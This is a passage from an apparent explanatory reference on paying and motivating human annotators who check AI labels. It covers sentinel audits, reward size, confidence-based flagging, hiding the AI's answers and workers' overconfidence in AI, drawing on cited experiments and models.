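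An eye-tracking experiment with 32 students helps to explain this. Planting raised the share of targets found from 68.0% to 75.6%, but students did not search more thoroughly. They looked at about 17 of the 24 shapes on screens without a target, with or without planting. With planting, they looked first at shapes that resembled the letter that Becker and colleagues planted most often. In the model's terms, planting mostly made the same effort better at finding one kind of target, rather than increasing effort.

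This is another reason to make sentinel errors realistic. The students had nothing to gain from recognising planted targets and ignoring the rest, yet the mismatch still mattered. If a principal plants only swapped digits, annotators may come to look mainly for those, without intending to neglect anything. Their sentinel scores would then rise, but they would catch no more accounting errors than before.

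It is unclear how far this applies to reading a table or judging a video. Becker and colleagues chose a T and an O because they share no features, whereas real errors have more in common. They suggest that planting a varied set of weapons, for example, might help people find weapons in general, but nobody has yet shown this. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports a less favourable result from a task modelled on medical work, where people did not detect more when known targets were inserted than when two people screened each image.

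### Is it the feedback?

Planting targets in these experiments made targets more common and also let students learn whether they had found them. To separate these effects, Becker and colleagues ran a fourth experiment with 81 students, in which 80% of the planted targets were one letter and 20% the other. Half the students received feedback on the planted screens. For the rest, those screens looked exactly like ordinary ones.

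Planting targets helped students in both groups find more of them. On ordinary screens, the share of targets found rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the letter planted more often and from 66.9% to 69.9% for the other letter, though the second rise could be chance. The gain did not depend significantly on feedback, so frequency seems to be the main cause. The students with feedback found more targets overall (75.1% compared with 68.0%), but that average includes the half of the experiment in which nobody received feedback, so some of their lead may come from chance differences between the groups.

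Feedback did seem to matter for the letter planted less often. Without it, students found no more of these targets than before, and with it they found slightly more. Becker and colleagues suggest that feedback may motivate people, or that it may make them notice planted targets they would otherwise miss, and so realise how common those targets are.

They recommend immediate feedback, especially after a miss. That conflicts with reporting sentinel bonuses only at the end of a batch to hide what sentinels look like. A principal can give feedback straight away if the sentinels are indistinguishable from ordinary tasks, but probably not if the same few sentinels are reused or a simple script makes them.

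### Paying more for rarer targets

In theory, halving the sentinel rate and doubling the bonus leaves a risk-neutral annotator's effort unchanged. One experiment in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023) comes close to testing this claim, although that was not the study's aim.

Each of the four experiments had 36 participants, recruited through Prolific. Participants memorised three household objects, such as a kettle, a helmet and a cup, and then decided whether any of them was among eight objects on a screen. Half the screens contained one of the memorised objects. Of those screens, 70% contained the first object, 20% the second and 10% the third. In the experiments with rewards, correct answers given within a second earned points, and each point was a ticket in a lottery with three £25 prizes.

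In one experiment, the common object was worth one point, the middle one two and the rare one seven. Frequency multiplied by reward was 0.7 for both the common object (0.7 × 1) and the rare one (0.1 × 7). People still found the rare object more slowly and missed it more often, so the product of frequency and reward was not all that mattered.

The higher reward did help. When the rare object was worth seven points, the odds of missing it were about four times those of missing the common one, compared with about seven times in another experiment where every object was worth two points. Both ratios are calculated from the reported regression results. Hadjipanayi and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the data, and the evidence is stronger for speed than for accuracy.

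If annotators behave the same way, a $50 bonus on 1% of tasks will produce less care than a $5 bonus on 10%, even among people who don't mind risk. This would strengthen the case for frequent audits with modest bonuses. But a one-second search is very different from checking a document. People may have recognised the common object faster just because they had seen it more often, and a document checker has time to overcome that kind of advantage.

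Other studies disagree about how much larger rewards improve detection. According to Hadjipanayi and colleagues, Navalpakkam and colleagues found that a larger reward for spotting rare targets restored detection, but Won and Leber, and Clark and Gilchrist, found otherwise. Most of these experiments used a single target, and none involved an AI that had already proposed an answer.

### Fictional threats in real baggage

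Airports have planted fake threats in routine baggage screening on a large scale. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that adds pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to some scans of passengers' bags. Many countries require this software. A security officer who reports one of the fake threats learns immediately that it was not real.

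Threat image projection resembles a sentinel scheme in most respects. The employer knows the right answer, decides how often the fictional threats appear and does not say in advance which bags contain them. The main difference is that officers risk a penalty for missing threats, while annotators in a sentinel scheme would earn a bonus for finding planted errors. In the United States, Becker and colleagues write, officers whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training. Limited liability rules out large fines, but an employer can still impose retraining. A platform that hires people for ten-minute tasks has few comparable penalties besides refusing them further work.

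There is some evidence that the system helps. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rates rose at airports that adopted it, compared with airports that had not, and in which officers said it made the work more engaging. But adopting the system makes threats appear more often, gives officers feedback and puts them under closer supervision all at once, so the comparison cannot show which of these raised detection. The airports that adopted it may also have differed from the others in ways that affected the result.

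Riz à Porta and colleagues found that some planted images look unrealistic, either because the software leaves visible traces or because the threat appears in an implausible place. An officer who learns to spot those traces can score well without getting better at finding real weapons. Outsiders can't check how often this happens, because the American performance data are classified.

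## When is it better to change the workflow than the pay?

The payment rules so far assume that somebody should check the AI's labels. With a very good AI, checking may not be worth its price. In the running example, an annotator at effort 0.5 catches half the errors of an AI that is wrong on 1% of tasks. If an uncaught error costs the principal L dollars, this saves 0.005L per task, while base pay and the expected sentinel bonus cost $0.50. Checking therefore pays only if an uncaught error costs more than $100. (This figure and later ones without a named source are the reference's own arithmetic.)

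The true threshold is slightly higher, at about $111, because the principal discards the one task in ten that is a sentinel. It is $133 if each sentinel costs $1 to make. The threshold falls to $22 when the AI is wrong on 5% of tasks and rises to $1,111 when it is wrong on 0.1%. Changing the bonus doesn't lower the threshold, because $5 already gives the lowest cost per error caught at this sentinel rate. Sentinels keep the pay needed to motivate effort from rising as the AI improves, but checkers must still review more tasks to find each error. If an error costs the principal less than the threshold, the principal should accept the AI's labels unchecked or find a cheaper way to organise the work.

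### A less reliable AI

Under accuracy-based pay, annotators check a worse AI more carefully. In the running example, where effort is pR, moving from an AI with error rate p₁ to a worse one with error rate p₂ leaves fewer errors after review only if

R × (p₁ + p₂) > 1.

Raising the error rate from 15% to 25% therefore helps if the reward for each correct label is more than $2.50. Raising it from 1% to 2% helps only if the reward is more than $33, which few principals would pay.

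Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters. Each recruiter read 44 job applications, 12 for practice and then 32 that counted, and decided whether the applicant was good enough at mathematics to interview. The applications used data from an international survey of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua knew the real scores. Recruiters received their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, and up to $20 more for accuracy. Some worked alone, and others had an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was.

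Recruiters with the 75% AI spent longer on each application than those with the 85% AI and followed its advice less often. They also judged applicants better, but the difference was statistically significant only on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence, not on a simple count of right and wrong decisions. The advantage came almost entirely from experienced recruiters. Recruiters with the perfect AI did best, and those with either imperfect AI did better on average than those working alone.

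The experiment suggests that people can sometimes work better with a mediocre AI than with a fairly good one, but it gives little reason to replace a 99% accurate AI with a 98% accurate one.

A weaker AI also has no advantage once the principal uses sentinels, because annotators' effort then no longer depends on the AI's error rate. Sentinels and a weaker AI both expose annotators to more wrong labels, but the principal can remove planted errors afterwards, while a weaker AI's errors stay in the data if annotators miss them. Choosing a weaker AI is therefore a poor substitute for sentinels when the principal can plant errors.

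### Errors in predictable places

Knowing where the AI fails would be more useful. According to Knowledge at Wharton, organisations benefit when an AI is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, because people can then concentrate their checking on the weak ones.

Suppose the AI is still wrong on 1% of all tasks, but all its errors fall among 5% of tasks that the principal can flag in advance. The error rate on flagged tasks is then 20%, and a reward of $2.50 keeps effort at 0.5. If the principal cannot tell the tasks apart, the same effort requires a reward of $50. The table compares the cost of a batch of 100,000 labels, excluding the cost of making sentinels and verifying labels.

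| Arrangement | Total pay | Errors left | Pay per error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every label unread | $0 | 1,000 | – |
| Accuracy-based pay on all tasks | $4,975,000 | 500 | $9,950 |
| Sentinel audits on all tasks | $55,556 | 500 | $111 |
| Accuracy-based pay on flagged tasks | $11,250 | 500 | $22.50 |
| Sentinel audits on flagged tasks | $2,778 | 500 | $5.56 |

The last column is also the break-even cost of an uncaught error. Flagging makes ordinary accuracy-based pay affordable, and cheaper than auditing every task. Combining flags with sentinels costs even less, as long as the sentinels look like flagged tasks.

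The main weakness is that flags miss some errors. If a fifth of the AI's errors are in unflagged tasks, 600 errors remain instead of 500, and a larger bonus for checking flagged tasks cannot help catch the errors in unflagged ones. The principal may not notice these errors, because nobody checks the unflagged tasks. Even a careful review of 1,000 of them would find only about two errors.

Annotators may also be bad at predicting where the AI will fail. An AI can do difficult work and still miscount the letters in "strawberry". *Human Learning about AI* (2024) studies whether people rely too much on what is hard for humans when they predict an AI's performance. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that workers rely on AI more for harder and less predictable tasks, even when it is less accurate on them. The principal should therefore base flags on measured error rates, or on the AI's confidence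 if the AI makes more errors when its confidence is low.

The online fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues supports sorting cases by the AI's confidence. The best policy they found automated the cases where the AI was confident and sent the uncertain ones to people, along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of sorting. People gave the AI too little weight, mainly because they overestimated how precise their own information was.

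### Hiding the AI's label

If showing the AI's label adds so little, the principal could hide it. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes the abstract of a study in which radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight and ignored its overlap with their own. According to the study, unless those mistakes can be corrected, each case should usually go to either a radiologist or the AI, rather than to a radiologist with AI help.

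Hiding the AI's label also restores the incentive to work, because the annotator has nothing to copy. Suppose a task has two possible labels, an idle annotator guesses right half the time, and a fully careful one is always right. Each unit of effort then raises the chance of a correct label by 0.5, however accurate the AI is. A reward of $1 per correct label produces effort of 0.5, for an expected payment of 75 cents.

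But these annotators are right only 75% of the time, while the AI is right 99% of the time. Their labels differ from the AI's on 25.5% of tasks, and the AI is wrong in only about 3% of those disagreements. Someone would have to settle all of them to find a few errors. A $2 reward would produce full effort, and every disagreement would then be an AI error, but the principal would pay $200 per error found. The annotators would also lose the time AI drafts save. On flagged tasks with a 20% error rate, the price falls to $10 per error. That may be worthwhile if seeing the AI's answer makes people overlook its mistakes.

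Hiding the AI's label on some tasks gives annotators no reason to check it on the others, because they can see whether the label is hidden. The same $1 reward produces effort of only 0.01 when the label is visible and the AI is wrong on 1% of tasks.

Hiding the AI's labels replaces sentinel audits for tasks that people do without seeing a draft. It can also help with audits of other tasks, where an expert labels a random sample to find real AI mistakes to use as sentinels. The expert will miss fewer of these mistakes without seeing the AI's answers.

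### When people think the AI is better than it is

People can also stop checking because they are wrong about how good the AI is. Qi and Wang, in *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration*, model a worker with a fixed number of hours, C, who earns one unit for each successful project. Setting up a project takes time t₀. The AI then attempts it and fails with probability p, and the worker reviews the result for time t, which catches a failure with probability 1 − exp(−t). The expected number of successes is

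[1 − p × exp(−t)] × C / (t + t₀).

A longer review makes each project more likely to succeed, but leaves time for fewer projects. The best review time t satisfies t + t₀ + 1 = exp(t)/p. If p is at or below 1/(1 + t₀), the worker does best not to review.

Larger AI models fail less often. Qi and Wang model the failure rate as p = exp(−αs), where s is the AI's scale and α is how effectively scale reduces failure on this kind of task. Workers know the scale but may misjudge α. If they think α is twice its true value, they believe the failure rate is p² instead of p, so they expect an AI that fails 70% of the time to fail only 49% of the time.

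The table shows how this mistake affects a worker with 100 hours and a one-hour set-up time, calculated from the formulas above. One hour of review catches about 63% of failures.

| Projects the AI gets right alone | Successes if the worker knows this | Successes if the worker overestimates the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 31.8 | 31.8 |
| 10% | 33.4 | 33.2 |
| 20% | 35.6 | 33.8 |
| 30% | 38.5 | 30.0 |
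| 40% | 42.8 | 40.0 |
| 50% | 50.0 | 50.0 |

When the AI improves from 20% to 30%, the overconfident worker cuts review from about 27 minutes per project to zero. Output falls from 33.8 to 30.0, below what the worker would achieve without AI. Qi and Wang prove that such a drop occurs whenever workers overestimate the AI by a large enough factor.

The drop affects mediocre AIs more than excellent ones. In this example, nobody should review an AI that is right at least half the time, so overestimating its accuracy does no harm. At a 1% error rate, review is worthwhile only if setting up a project takes more than 99 hours. The model also treats a failed project as earning nothing, but a wrong label can do expensive damage.

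In the model, the firm pays for the AI on every project, but the worker ignores that cost. The firm therefore wants longer reviews than the worker chooses, even if the worker judges the AI correctly. The gap widens if the worker overestimates the AI. If a larger AI reduces output, profit falls even faster, because workers rush through more projects and the firm pays for the AI on each one.

One remedy Qi and Wang study is to charge workers part of the AI's cost. In the example with an AI that is right 30% of the time, if the firm charges the overconfident worker a tenth of a unit per project, the worker reviews each project for about ten minutes and output rises from 30.0 to 34.9, which benefits the firm. But after the charge the worker keeps only 26.3, less than the 31.8 they would keep working without AI. They continue using it because they mistakenly expect to keep 41.6.

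Workers who judge the AI correctly may stop using it if the charge is too high. In Qi and Wang's numerical examples, the firm can pass on the full cost of a cheap AI to workers but should pay part of the cost of an expensive one. Qi and Wang cite a survey in which 31% of British employees who use generative AI at work pay for it themselves. However, the charge has to apply to each project, because a monthly subscription would not give those employees a reason to spend longer on each task.

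Charging annotators per task would amount to cutting their base pay. In the running example, this has no effect on effort because the number of tasks is fixed. If annotators can choose how many tasks to do in an hour, base pay rewards them for rushing. Moving some of it into the sentinel bonus would encourage longer checks, as the charge would, without billing anyone, but it would make pay less certain.

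The other remedy is to correct workers' beliefs, for example by publishing the AI's failure rates on relevant tasks. In the example, this raises output from 30.0 to 38.5. It always helps the workers, but it can reduce the firm's profit if workers slightly underestimate the AI, because the firm was benefiting from their extra caution. Qi and Wang expect mistaken beliefs to last, since AI models change quickly and people often see the outcome only when they follow the AI's advice.

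Telling annotators the AI's true error rate does not by itself solve incentive collapse. If the AI is wrong on 1% of tasks and the reward is $10, an annotator who thinks it is wrong on only 0.5% works at effort 0.05, and learning the true rate raises that only to 0.1. With sentinel audits, the principal can tell annotators that the AI has improved without giving them a reason to check less.

### Better AI and larger rewards can backfire

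Huang and colleagues find that improving the AI or paying more for success can help an institution with some workers and hurt it with others. A better AI can lower a worker's success rate by changing who does the work, as it did for the worker who gave up manual work when the AI improved. The same improvement raises the success rate of someone who already hands every task to the AI unchecked. An institution with both kinds of worker could gain or lose overall.

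Larger rewards backfire for a different reason. Suppose the institution gives the worker one unit of its own benefit from each success. The table uses Huang and colleagues' default values for three workers who cannot spot AI errors. The institution's payoff includes its share of the worker's effort cost.

| Cost of doing the task by hand | What the worker does after the transfer | Institution's payoff before | Institution's payoff after |
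|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keeps working by hand | 7.20 | 6.45 |
| 1.45 | Switches from the AI to working by hand | 4.90 | 6.32 |
| 3 | Keeps handing tasks to the AI | 4.90 | 4.25 |

A larger reward changes a worker's behaviour only if the worker is already close to switching. It never lowers a worker's success rate in this model, because it only gives success more weight against effort. The institution can still lose, because it pays more for successes it would have had anyway. The same waste makes accuracy-based pay expensive when the AI is nearly always right.

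Huang and colleagues also consider paying directly for verification where the institution can observe it. In their example, each unit of verification effort costs the worker 1 and earns a payment of 0.2. This lowers the skill at which checking becomes worthwhile by a fifth. If the AI is right 95% of the time and the worker's cost of doing the task is 2.5, the threshold falls from 1.25 to 1. The payment does not shrink as the AI improves, because the worker receives it whether or not there is an error to find.

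Principals can rarely observe how carefully an annotator checks, and an annotator paid for clicks may simply click more. Paying for an action works better when it is a specific step the annotator would otherwise skip, with sentinels used to reward the care that follows.

In the earlier example, opening the source document is 20 cents' worth of trouble for the annotator, and no sentinel bonus alone could produce an effort of 0.5. But if the principal pays 7.5 cents for opening the document and still offers the $5 bonus, the annotator just breaks even on opening it and then chooses an effort of 0.5. The total cost is 57.5 cents per task.
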